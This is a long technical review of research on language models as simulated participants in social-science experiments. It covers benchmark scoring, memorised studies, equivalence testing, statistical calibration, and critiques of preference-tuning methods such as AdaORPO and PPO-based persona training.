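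A language model extracts the design, statistical tests and results from each article and drafts the code. People check its work against the article. Laboratory tasks are converted to text, so in the bargaining games, for instance, the agents divide imaginary dollars, even though some of the original participants divided real money.

In one of the studies, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman whose decision had a side effect on the environment. Half read that the effect was harmful and half that it was helpful. In the first group, 82% said the chairman had caused the effect intentionally, compared with 23% in the second. In the reconstruction, each simulated participant reads one version, answers the same yes-or-no question and rates how much blame or praise the chairman deserves. The program does not ask the model what Knobe found, but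 applies the original statistical tests to the simulated answers.

Each model takes part under four designs:

- **Blank:** the model receives only the task.
- **Role-play:** it also receives an instruction to act as a human participant.
- **Demographic:** the prompt adds details such as age, gender and education, drawn where possible from the original sample.
- **Backstory:** the prompt adds a short life story, for example of a landscape architect who grows vegetables and plays golf with his brother on Sundays.

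By default, each condition has as many simulated participants as the original had real ones, for a total of 6,588 per combination of model and design.

### Scoring agreement with the human result

Comparing whether both results are statistically significant would be crude, since p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 reflect almost the same evidence but fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold. Liu and colleagues instead calculate a Bayes factor, *B*, which states how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an effect is *B*/(1 + *B*). They split this probability between a positive and a negative effect and compute the Probability Alignment Score:

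PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Here h₊, h₋ and h₀ are the probabilities of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect given the human data, and a₊, a₋ and a₀ are the corresponding probabilities given the simulated data. PAS is the probability that the same one of these three cases holds for both sets of data.

The first paper gives an example from a study of false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as we do. The human data put the probability of an effect at almost 1. If a simulation produced a Bayes factor of only 0.15, the probability of an effect there would be 0.15/1.15, or 0.13, and PAS could be no higher than about 0.13. (The paper gives 0.20, which does not follow from its formula.)

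The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares effect sizes across all the tests:

ECS = 1 − (mean squared difference between simulated and human effects) / (the difference expected if the two were uncorrelated)

An ECS of 1 means exact agreement. Unlike a correlation, ECS falls when the simulated effects have the wrong scale. If the human effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a simulation doubles each one, the correlation is 1 but ECS is 0.44.

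To see what good scores would look like, Liu and colleagues simulated exact repeats of each human study, using the original sample size and assuming the published effect was the true one. These repeats averaged 0.85 on PAS and 0.97 on ECS.

### Results by model and discipline

The table shows the demographic design, which had the highest average PAS of the four.

| Model | Individual cognition | Strategic games | Social psychology | Overall PAS | ECS |
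|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.539 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.539 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.511 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.509 | 0.112 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.464 | 0.193 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.458 | 0.208 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.450 | 0.115 |
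| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.449 | −0.008 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.427 | 0.206 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.422 | 0.123 |

No configuration came close to an exact repeat. The best PAS was 0.589, for GPT-5 Nano with backstories, and the best ECS was 0.292, for the same model with the role-play instruction. Averaged over all models and designs, PAS was 0.53 in social psychology, 0.50 in individual cognition and 0.35 in strategic games. Each field had only four studies, so a different selection could change that order.

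The averages combine clear successes and clear failures. A quarter of the individual test scores were above 0.9, and 31% were below 0.1. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size, excluding cases where the human effect was close to zero.

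In a well-known framing problem, people prefer a certain outcome when the options are framed as gains and a gamble when the same options are framed as losses. Most simulated samples preferred the certain outcome under both framings. They reproduced Knobe's result but exaggerated it, typically giving figures of 96% and 0%, compared with 82% and 23% for people.

The effect-size scores may be somewhat too harsh, because the published effects are doubtful. The original framing study found a standardised effect of 1.05, but a later meta-analysis estimated it at 0.31. The gap between offers in two bargaining games was 1.58 in the original study and about 0.40 in a meta-analysis. A simulation that matched the meta-analyses, which are probably more accurate, would be scored as seriously understating both effects. But this cannot be the main problem, because the simulations overestimated effects more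 often than they underestimated them.

Describing the simulated participants in more detail helped little. Telling a model to act as a human participant slightly lowered the average PAS, adding demographic details raised it by 0.034, and adding a backstory left it almost unchanged. Backstories improved agreement noticeably on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and reduced it on 11.

*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from splitting the task into three separate calls to the model. The first infers personality traits from the profile, without the experiment in its prompt. The second predicts how such a person would feel in the situation, and the third selects an answer. The method beat the other prompts on two of the 12 studies, but the scoring is lenient because it divides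 the error in a difference between two proportions by 2. If people show an effect of 20 percentage points, a simulation that shows no effect would still score 0.90 on that component.

The ranking of methods also depends on how the scores are calculated. In the first HumanStudy-Bench paper, drawing each answer from one of the ten models at random gave a lower PAS than the median single model. In the later paper, a similar mixture scored 0.522 and beat nine of the ten models. Between the two papers, Liu and colleagues dropped hypotheses without clear follow-up support and changed how they averaged the scores.

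No study explains why GPT-4 did so well on the 70 survey experiments when newer models do so poorly here. Many of the ten models are small or inexpensive, but Gemini 3 Flash is hardly weaker than GPT-4, so the type of experiment probably matters more. Reading a message and rating an opinion resembles the text that models learn from more than playing a bargaining game does. The survey experiments also had about 1,700 participants each, so their results are less noisy than those of many older studies.

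### Memorised experiments

A model's training data may include reports of a famous experiment, so the model could repeat the published result without simulating anyone. That success would not carry over to new experiments, where researchers would most want to use the model.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) therefore uses a less famous game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The typical choice among the 108 people in the original study was 17, three steps down from 20. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models, and the advanced models other than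 GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20.

The models also differed from people in how they responded to changes in the rules, which is the more direct test of a treatment effect. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People chose 19 more often under this rule, but the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. Another variant set the same cost for any request below 20. People's choices did not change significantly, but those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly.

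Gao and colleagues then asked the models to state the rules of this game and of the "beauty contest", a well-known guessing game. Earlier researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. The models stated its rules correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never did so for the shekel game. Gao and colleagues suggest that good results on classic games may come from memory. Their models date from early 2024, but the low scores for strategic games in HumanStudy-Bench indicate that later models also do poorly on this kind of task.

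The first HumanStudy-Bench paper tests the same explanation and finds little support for it. Rewording the materials of two studies, or removing the names in them, lowered average PAS by at most 0.052. The researchers also asked two models whether they recognised the studies:

| Model | Knobe study: recognised | Knobe study: PAS | Trust game: recognised | Trust game: PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
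| GPT-OSS 120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

DeepSeek nearly always recognised the trust game, in which one player sends money that is tripled before the other decides how much to return, but it failed to reproduce how people play. Recognising a study is therefore not enough to simulate its participants. The Knobe result is harder to interpret, because a model that cannot name a study may still have learned its typical answers. These checks cover only two of the 12 studies.

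Memorization might even make a simulation less accurate. Texts about a famous game often include the theoretically best strategy, and a model that has memorized that strategy may play more rationally than the real participants did.

### Prompts that reveal the expected answer

Participants who guess the purpose of an experiment sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and a prompt can have a similar effect on a model. When Gao and colleagues added three example answers with reasons to the shekel game, the models' choices clustered around the examples, whether these were high or low. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the original participants' choices and reasons produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one. Gao and colleagues regard this as imitation of the fine-tuning data, which gives no indication of how the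 model would behave in another game.

Even without examples, the study materials may reveal the researcher's hypothesis. A message that most people support climate action, followed by questions about the reader's own intentions, has a fairly obvious purpose. Liu and colleagues tested for this in the first HumanStudy-Bench paper by rewriting the prompts, and PAS varied by at most 0.088. But the rewritten prompts contained the same information, so a model that could infer the hypothesis from one version could probably infer it from the others. Showing each simulated participant only one condition is a better safeguard, because the model cannot compare conditions.

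Prompts can also leave out too much. If a prompt gives the price of a coat but does not describe the customer, the model may simulate a richer customer when the price is higher, so the conditions differ in both price and customer wealth. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by using the same persona in both conditions.

### What a matching effect proves

Researchers often validate a simulation with an equivalence test. They choose a margin, such as 0.20 standard deviations, and count the simulated effect as a match if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human effect lies entirely inside that margin. Shao and colleagues point out that many real interventions have almost no effect, so anyone who always predicted zero would often pass as well. The prediction of zero passes whenever

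|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ,

where *b* is the human effect, SE is its standard error and δ is the margin. With an effect of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.04, the left side is about 0.12, so zero passes at a margin of 0.20. All these numbers are available before the simulation runs.

In the archive of 70 experiments, GPT-4's predictions passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. Predicting zero effect every time would have passed on 72. Both passed on 42, so those 42 are no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments. The other 16 are good evidence, because a simulation that ignored the treatments would have produced fewer than two such cases by chance. Matching a near-zero effect still has some value, since the model did not predict a large effect that wasn't there, as models often did in the experiments that Cui and colleagues re-ran.

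The human data can also be too imprecise for a fair test. No independent simulation, however good, can pass if the margin is at or below 1.645 times the standard error of the human estimate. At a margin of 0.10, this ruled out a match on 63% of the comparisons. A human study with two groups needs about 540 people in each for that margin to be usable.

Shao and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments about climate change. One had 4,003 American participants, some of whom read that 79% of the public thinks people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed intentions to speak up, either among the participants (0.007 standard deviations) or in Claude's simulation (0.028). This counted as a match, but a prediction of zero would have matched too. Two other models also matched, although they predicted small effects in the opposite direction.

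The message shifted people's beliefs about public opinion by 0.351 standard deviations, but it shifted simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. Claude did reproduce one pattern, in which participants who had most underestimated public support changed their beliefs the most, and this relationship was almost as strong in the simulation as among real people.

A second study simulated five-person discussions of a problem with 30 relevant facts, some known to only one member. In the human experiment, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9. Claude's simulated groups mentioned 27.2 facts without a facilitator, so a facilitator could add at most 2.8. Adding one raised the number by 1.0.

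From these cases, Shao and colleagues derive a procedure in five steps:

1. State what the simulation is for, which effect it must match and how large an error is acceptable.
2. Before running it, calculate from the human data whether predicting zero would pass and whether any simulation could.
3. Afterwards, report whether the simulation passes where predicting zero fails.
4. Add checks suited to the claim, such as whether the effect has the right direction, whether the control group leaves room for it, and whether any automatic coding makes different errors in the two groups.
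5. Report every outcome, including the failures.

They added the zero check after seeing the results of the climate study, and they call the reanalysis of the archive exploratory. But the check is simple arithmetic on published human results, so other researchers can easily apply it.

### When a simulated result can stand in for a human one

The tests so far apply to experiments whose human results are known. A researcher who wants to replace human participants in a new experiment has to assume that simulated and human results will continue to agree. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, give two conditions that together are sufficient to justify this assumption.

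The first condition is that the model has not trained on the experiments used to check it, or on the related experiments to which the researcher wants to generalise. Otherwise its measured accuracy may be too high. This is a reason to use models with public training data, or experiments newer than the training data. Of 53 comparisons of models with human participants in one review, only the study by Hewitt and colleagues compared model and human predictions on new scenarios. A researcher can also do without this condition by listing every scenario of interest, such as all versions of a game with certain numbers of players and stakes, and testing the model on a random sample of them.

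The second condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones leaves the quantity of interest unchanged. For a treatment effect, the average error must be the same in both groups, as it was in Simulation A. High accuracy on individual answers does not ensure this. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals computed from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

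Checking the second condition requires the human results that the simulation was meant to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore reject simply substituting simulated participants for people in confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis and reports the answer as a finding. Better prompts may reduce the errors, as may fine-tuning on past experiments, which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, but neither can guarantee that the errors cancel. Hullman and colleagues do see a use for simulations in exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of several treatments to test on people.

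For confirmatory work, they recommend statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. Suppose the council runs its letter experiment on 300 residents and also simulates those same residents. The letter raises support by 11 points among the real residents and by 16 points in the simulation, so the simulation overstates the effect by 5 points. If a simulation of 5,000 other residents gives an effect of 15 points, subtracting those 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 10.

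The correction removes the simulation's average error if the 300 residents are a random sample of the same population. It adds more precision when the simulated answers follow the real ones closely, but Hullman and colleagues warn that the gain may be modest where behaviour varies a lot. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) sets out when several such methods improve precision, and provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

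## Tuning models for consistent answers: the AdaORPO method

A researcher can try to improve the model itself instead of correcting a simulation's results with human data. After testing 14 models on TrustSim, Huang and colleagues used the same items to train the seven whose weights are public. Their method, AdaORPO, is short for "Adaptive Learning Rate Based ORPO". ORPO is a preference-tuning method from earlier in 2024, and AdaORPO adjusts how far each training step moves the model.

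### From imitation to preference tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of an example answer, but it doesn't directly lower the probability of a bad answer to the same prompt. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the better answer from each pair of answers. The probability of the worse answers also rose, sometimes above that of the better ones. In a simulation, training a model on a narcissistic psychologist's dismissive reply could also make a gracious reply more probable, since both are about colleagues and their opinions.

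Preference tuning uses both answers. In the older approach, developers train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to raise the main model's score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and minimises

L = −log σ(β log[P(w)/P_ref(w)] − β log[P(l)/P_ref(l)])

Here *w* is the preferred answer, *l* is the rejected one, P is the probability under the model in training, and P_ref is the probability under the frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pairs affect the model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected answer does. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*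 (2025) notes that DPO is more stable to train than the older approach but depends heavily on accurate preference data, and that wrong labels can distort the resulting model.

DPO normally follows a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. ORPO combines the two steps. It also needs no frozen copy of the model, which saves memory and halves the number of model runs per batch.

### Building the training pairs

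AdaORPO starts with answers that the judge, GPT-4o, has already graded. To train GLM-4, for example, the procedure is:

1. Take a TrustSim prompt and look up GPT-4o's verdict on GLM-4's answer.
2. If the answer passed, skip the prompt.
3. If it failed, collect the other models' answers that passed and pick the one with the highest rating.
4. Store the prompt with that answer as the preferred one and GLM-4's own answer as the rejected one.

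The simulated psychologist example shows what a training pair might look like. GPT-4o rated Mistral-7B's open-minded reply 1 and GPT-4o-mini's dismissive reply 4. If no other model had a higher-rated passing answer, Mistral-7B would be trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's reply.

AdaORPO trains the model on pairs that are fixed before training starts and never grades the model's new answers, although Huang and colleagues describe the method as based on reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how they chose the best of several passing answers to a self-report question, since GPT-4o gave 1-to-5 ratings only to open-ended answers.

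A strong model yields few pairs because it fails few prompts. Training used half of the 740 items, so Llama-3.1-70B, which failed about 6% of the time on each type of question, could have yielded only about 44 pairs, and Mistral-7B about 260. Training ran through each model's pairs 20 times.

### The loss and the learning rate

For each pair, AdaORPO adds a fine-tuning term and a preference term:

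L = L_SFT + λ L_OR

L_SFT = −log P(w)

L_OR = −log σ(log[P(w)/P(l)])

In the fine-tuning term, P(w) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long answers are not penalised for their length. The worked example below assumes the same averaging in the preference term. Huang and colleagues set λ, the weight of the preference term, to 0.1.

The learning rate determines how far the model's parameters move at each step. AdaORPO multiplies a base rate η by the average rating of the preferred answers in the batch:

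learning rate = η × average rating

The idea is to learn more from batches with better examples. Suppose a batch has four pairs (Huang and colleagues used eight):

| Pair | Rating of preferred answer | P(w) | P(l) | L_SFT | L_OR | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.609 | 1.386 | 1.748 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.204 | 0.981 | 1.302 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.986 |
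| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.470 | 0.740 |

The average loss is 1.194. The learning rate is the published base rate, 0.000008, multiplied by the average rating, 4.5, which gives 0.000036. The computer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, by an amount that depends on this rate.

The preference term accounts for only 7% of the loss in this batch, so training consists mostly of imitating the better answers. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that with λ at 0.1, the probability of the preferred answers rose but that of the rejected answers did not fall. In their tests, a λ of 1 gave better results on role-play but worse ones on mathematics and reasoning, so 0.1 may not be the best value for simulation.

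Huang and colleagues report no results for supervised fine-tuning alone, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using the rejected answers and how much from copying good ones. The comparison matters because ORPO beat supervised fine-tuning in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where an automatic scorer rated ORPO's answers higher 69% to 84% of the time.

### A ratio of probabilities or a ratio of odds

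The original ORPO loss has a different preference term:

L_OR = −log σ(log[odds(w)/odds(l)]), where odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y))

"OR" stands for odds ratio. Huang and colleagues print a ratio of probabilities instead and call the term an "ordinal regression loss". Ordinal regression is a method for predicting ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5, and neither formula does that. The name probably comes from misreading the abbreviation.

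For pair 1, the odds are 0.25 for the preferred answer and 1.5 for the rejected one, so the original term is 1.946, compared with 1.386 for the printed version. Hong and colleagues chose odds because a ratio of probabilities can push the rejected answer's probability too low while the model is still learning the task. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.6 and training continues until the preference term falls to about 0.1, the rejected answer's probability has to fall to 0.06 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.14 with odds. When Hong and colleagues trained a model both ways, the probability of the rejected answers collapsed much sooner with the probability ratio.

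The difference between the two ratios depends on per-token averaging, which *RainbowPO* (2024) includes explicitly in its ORPO formula. Huang and colleagues do not mention averaging in the preference term. Without it, the probability of a whole answer is so small that 1 − P is almost 1, and the two ratios are practically equal. But if both answers in pair 1 were 100 tokens long, the preference term would then be about 110, and even after multiplication by 0.1 it would be several times larger than the fine-tuning term.

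The researchers may have run the standard odds-ratio loss and only misprinted it in the paper. Their learning rate, λ, text length, batch size, optimiser and warm-up match those in *TRL*, an online tutorial on fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with a ready-made ORPO program. The main difference is that the tutorial goes through the data once and AdaORPO goes through it 20 times. The evidence is circumstantial, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

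The choice of ratio may not matter much. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight preference-tuning methods after tuning the settings of each, and found no consistent difference between methods that used odds and methods that used a ratio to a reference model.

They also found that ORPO works better in two stages. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the combined loss won 14.8% of comparisons against a reference model's answers. When it was fine-tuned first and then trained with the preference term alone, it won 24.1%, about the same as with DPO. Applying the combined loss to an already fine-tuned model gave only 13.4%. AdaORPO's setup is similar to this last one, since at least its Llama and Qwen models were already instruction-tuned. The experiment tested general instruction-following, so the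 result may not apply to simulation, but it suggests that AdaORPO might have worked better with a different training arrangement.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives satisfaction rates before training, after ordinary ORPO with a fixed learning rate, and after AdaORPO.

| Model | Self-report: before | Self-report: ORPO | Self-report: AdaORPO | Open-ended: before | Open-ended: ORPO | Open-ended: AdaORPO |
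|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66.6% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 70.8% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 70.5% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4 | 73.9% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.2% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 93.4% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
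| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 95.2% |

All 14 rates were higher after AdaORPO. The three weakest models gained between 6.6 and 9.2 percentage points, and the two 70B Llama models between 1.1 and 1.9. The strong models started with fewer failures, though. The number of failures fell by between 16% and 31% in every case except Qwen's open-ended answers, where it fell by 3%.

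Ratings of the open-ended answers barely moved. The increases ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 on the five-point scale.

### Different test items before and after

Huang and colleagues do not discuss the problems in the rest of this assessment, which is an analysis of their published figures and settings.

The rates before and after training apparently come from different sets of items. The "before" rates are from the main results, which cover all 740 items. The trained models should have been tested only on the half kept out of training, about 370 items, and Huang and colleagues do not report "before" rates for that half. The gains they report for GLM-4, Mixtral and Llama-3.1-70B match the differences from the full-benchmark rates. Readers cannot work out from the percentages how many items the trained models answered, because some percentages do not correspond to a whole number of answers out of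 either 370 or 740. The percentages may be averages of the rates for the ten subjects.

If the test half were slightly easier than the whole set, models would appear to improve even without training. A model that passes 80% of all 740 items would typically score about 1.5 points higher or lower on a randomly chosen half. For a model that passes 94%, the typical difference is 0.9 points, close to the entire gain for Llama-3.1-70B. The agreement among seven models does little to rule this out if they shared the same test half, because an easier half would raise all their scores.

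A test of 370 items is also small. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/370), or 2.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±4 points. Llama-3.1-70B's gain of one point, or about four answers, is within that margin. GLM-4, Mixtral and Mistral-7B gained too much for chance or an easier half to be a likely explanation, so training probably did raise their scores on TrustSim.

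It is less certain that AdaORPO would raise scores elsewhere. The same eight PhD students wrote the training and test items in the same format, and many of the expected answers follow the same pattern, in which a character with a strong trait does the most obvious thing. A model could learn this pattern from the training items and apply it to the test items. Leaving out whole subjects, for instance by training on nine and testing on law, would be a somewhat harder test.

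### A higher learning rate under another name

AdaORPO adds an adaptive learning rate to ordinary ORPO, and its effect is small. Training raised the satisfaction rate by an average of 4.3 points, of which the adaptive rate contributed 0.7 and ordinary ORPO the rest. The adaptive rate made a difference of less than 1.5 points in every case, and Qwen's self-report rate fell by 1.2 points. Ratings rose by an average of 0.01.

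Still, 13 of the 14 rates were higher with the adaptive version. The results are not independent, because both versions presumably trained and tested on the same items, but a pattern this consistent may reflect a real effect. The most likely explanation is that the model took larger steps during training. Each preferred answer is the best-rated passing answer from a large group of models, so nearly all probably received a 4 or a 5. Multiplying the learning rate by the average rating therefore makes it four to five times as high. If the ordinary ORPO runs used the base rate of 0.000008, they trained at a much lower rate throughout.

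If half of the preferred answers are rated 4 and half 5, the average over eight pairs typically differs from 4.5 by 0.18, so the adaptation would change the learning rate by only about 4%. A researcher could separate the two effects by training a model at a fixed rate of 0.000036, but Huang and colleagues report no such run. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method they compared, many of the advantages claimed in earlier papers disappeared.

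It is also somewhat unclear what the multiplier was. Huang and colleagues define it as the average rating but later refer to the "satisfaction rate" of the preferred answers. Every preferred answer has passed, so that rate is always 1, and multiplying by it would change nothing.

### The same judge in training and testing

GPT-4o identified the failed answers, selected the ones to imitate and graded the trained models. A model may therefore have learned to produce whatever GPT-4o rates highly, which could include a certain length or style as well as fidelity to the character. Scores on the test half can't rule this out, because GPT-4o graded those answers too. A second judge that had no part in choosing the training answers would help, as would human readers who did not know which answers came from a trained model.

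In one published example, GLM-4 played a New York stockbroker in 1928. Before training, his answer received a 3 because he worried about the boom. After training, he told clients to buy and hold and described buying on credit as a way to earn more, and his answer received a 5. The new answer fits the answer key better but is not clearly more realistic.

### Was the inconsistency rate lower?

Huang and colleagues introduced AdaORPO to reduce inconsistency, but their text and tables give only satisfaction rates and ratings for the trained models, not the inconsistency rate (the share of items on which the two verdicts differ).

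The published rates set only wide limits on the inconsistency rate. GLM-4's was between 1.8% and 50.3% before training and between 2.7% and 36.3% afterwards, so it could have risen or fallen. Qwen's lowest possible inconsistency rate rose from 1.3% to 3.8%, because training improved its self-report answers much more than its open-ended ones.

The training does not directly reward agreement between the two answers to an item. Each pair contains two models' answers to a single question, and the loss never compares a character's choice with that character's description of what they would do. Consistency could still improve as a side effect. If GLM-4's two verdicts on each item were unrelated, they would have differed on 38% of items before training and 30% afterwards, purely because both pass rates rose. A lower inconsistency rate alone would therefore not show that the simulated people had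 become more coherent.

### Similar methods since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a replication of AdaORPO or used it again under that name, but researchers have continued to build training data from judged simulations. Shi and colleagues had models play characters in simulated scenes and built preference pairs from the behaviour of different models in the same situation. They trained on these pairs with DPO and also tried supervised fine-tuning on the best examples.

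*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes a platform that repeats the process. One agent grades a simulated answer, another explains what is wrong with it, a third rewrites it, and a fourth trains the model on the result. Over four rounds, supervised fine-tuning improved two small models (1 and 1.5 billion parameters) by 3.0% to 3.7%, and DPO also produced steady gains. An LLM judge measured these gains too, so they are open to the same objection as AdaORPO's unless the researchers also checked them against people.

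Wang and colleagues, who built ReliMap, argue that a related group of studies, which fine-tune models on survey data, mostly equate reliability with a better final score and offer little insight into why simulations fail. The criticism also applies to AdaORPO, because a higher satisfaction rate could mean that a model makes better use of the persona, or only that it gives more emphatic answers.

This training may also make the simulated people more alike. If a group would split 70/30, training the model on a single preferred answer per prompt makes it give the majority's answer every time. Wang, Chen and Wen warn that reproducing one recorded answer "collapses the model onto one action". The same concern applies to AdaORPO, whose preferred answers do not come from people.

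ORPO may narrow the range further. Hong and colleagues generated five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar the five were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after fine-tuning and DPO. For Llama-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. More uniform answers help on TrustSim, which accepts one expected answer per question, but are a drawback in a simulated survey. Huang and colleagues did not compare any of the trained models with human response distributions, so AdaORPO's effect on fidelity is unknown.

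## Training on conversations and on the spread of human answers

AdaORPO trains models on single answers to scripted questions. It does not train a simulated patient to stay depressed for a whole conversation, or a simulated electorate to disagree in realistic proportions. Later researchers have addressed these problems separately. Abdulhai and colleagues turned one of their three conversation scores into a reward for staying in character. Wang, Chen and Wen train a model on the pooled answers of similar people so that it learns how answers vary, and others fine-tune models on the results of large surveys and experiments.

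### Rewarding each reply that fits the persona

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own text, receives a score for it, and changes so as to score higher next time. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way to play chat partners, students and patients. For a patient, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model reads the persona and the conversation so far, then writes the patient's next reply.
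2. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, gives a reward of 1 if the reply fits the persona and 0 if it does not.
3. A second model, which does not change during training, answers as the therapist.
4. When the conversations are finished, the training algorithm makes replies that earned more than expected more probable, and the others less probable.
5. The updated model holds new conversations, and the loop starts again.

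The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the model can move in one round. For each reply it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

Here *A* is the reward, including rewards from later turns, minus the expected reward, and ρ is the reply's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. "Clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. With that value, if a good reply had a probability of 0.010, raising it above 0.012 in that round does not improve the objective further. Without this limit, a few lucky rewards could change the model drastically.

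The researchers compared PPO with two simpler methods, supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 lines of dialogue generated by three models and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from replies individually labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need the matched pairs that DPO and ORPO use. It works from a fixed set of labelled replies, while PPO keeps collecting judgements of the model's latest replies. KTO and PPO both started from the fine-tuned model. The table gives the share of replies that fit the persona.

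| Role | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO raised the score by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, relative to the untuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, but the share of failed replies fell further, by 95%, 97% and 72% respectively. The trained patients still drifted somewhat, with their score falling from 0.95 in 10-turn conversations to 0.88 in 60-turn ones, less than half the untuned model's decline.

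For chat partners, reinforcement learning added almost nothing, since supervised fine-tuning had already reached 0.980. It mattered for students and patients, but there the comparison slightly understates what fine-tuning can do. The researchers fine-tuned on all the conversations, including replies the judge had rejected, so the model learned to imitate those too. Fine-tuning on only the approved replies would have been a stronger alternative that still needed little compute. Fine-tuning took about half an hour per role, compared with ten hours for PPO, which also has to keep the large judge running throughout.

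Simulated students and patients were less consistent after KTO training than with no training. This may be because the KTO labels covered only old conversations, so the model got no feedback on the new kinds of reply it had begun to produce.

The test used 40 new conversations per role with ten existing personas that were probably in the model's training data. The results therefore don't show how well the model would play a character absent from that data.

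### Did people notice the improvement?

The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the trained models, so the same objection applies as with AdaORPO. For example, a model playing a patient with imposter syndrome might learn to stop mentioning the fear that everything will come crashing down, because the judge wrongly marked that fear as out of character.

Human ratings could settle this. Of the 75 excerpts that people rated for consistency, 30 came from the tuned models. Abdulhai and colleagues write that these ratings confirm the improvement. The published figures show how well people agreed with the judge, but they don't include separate human scores for tuned and untuned models, so a reader can't tell how large the improvement looked to people.

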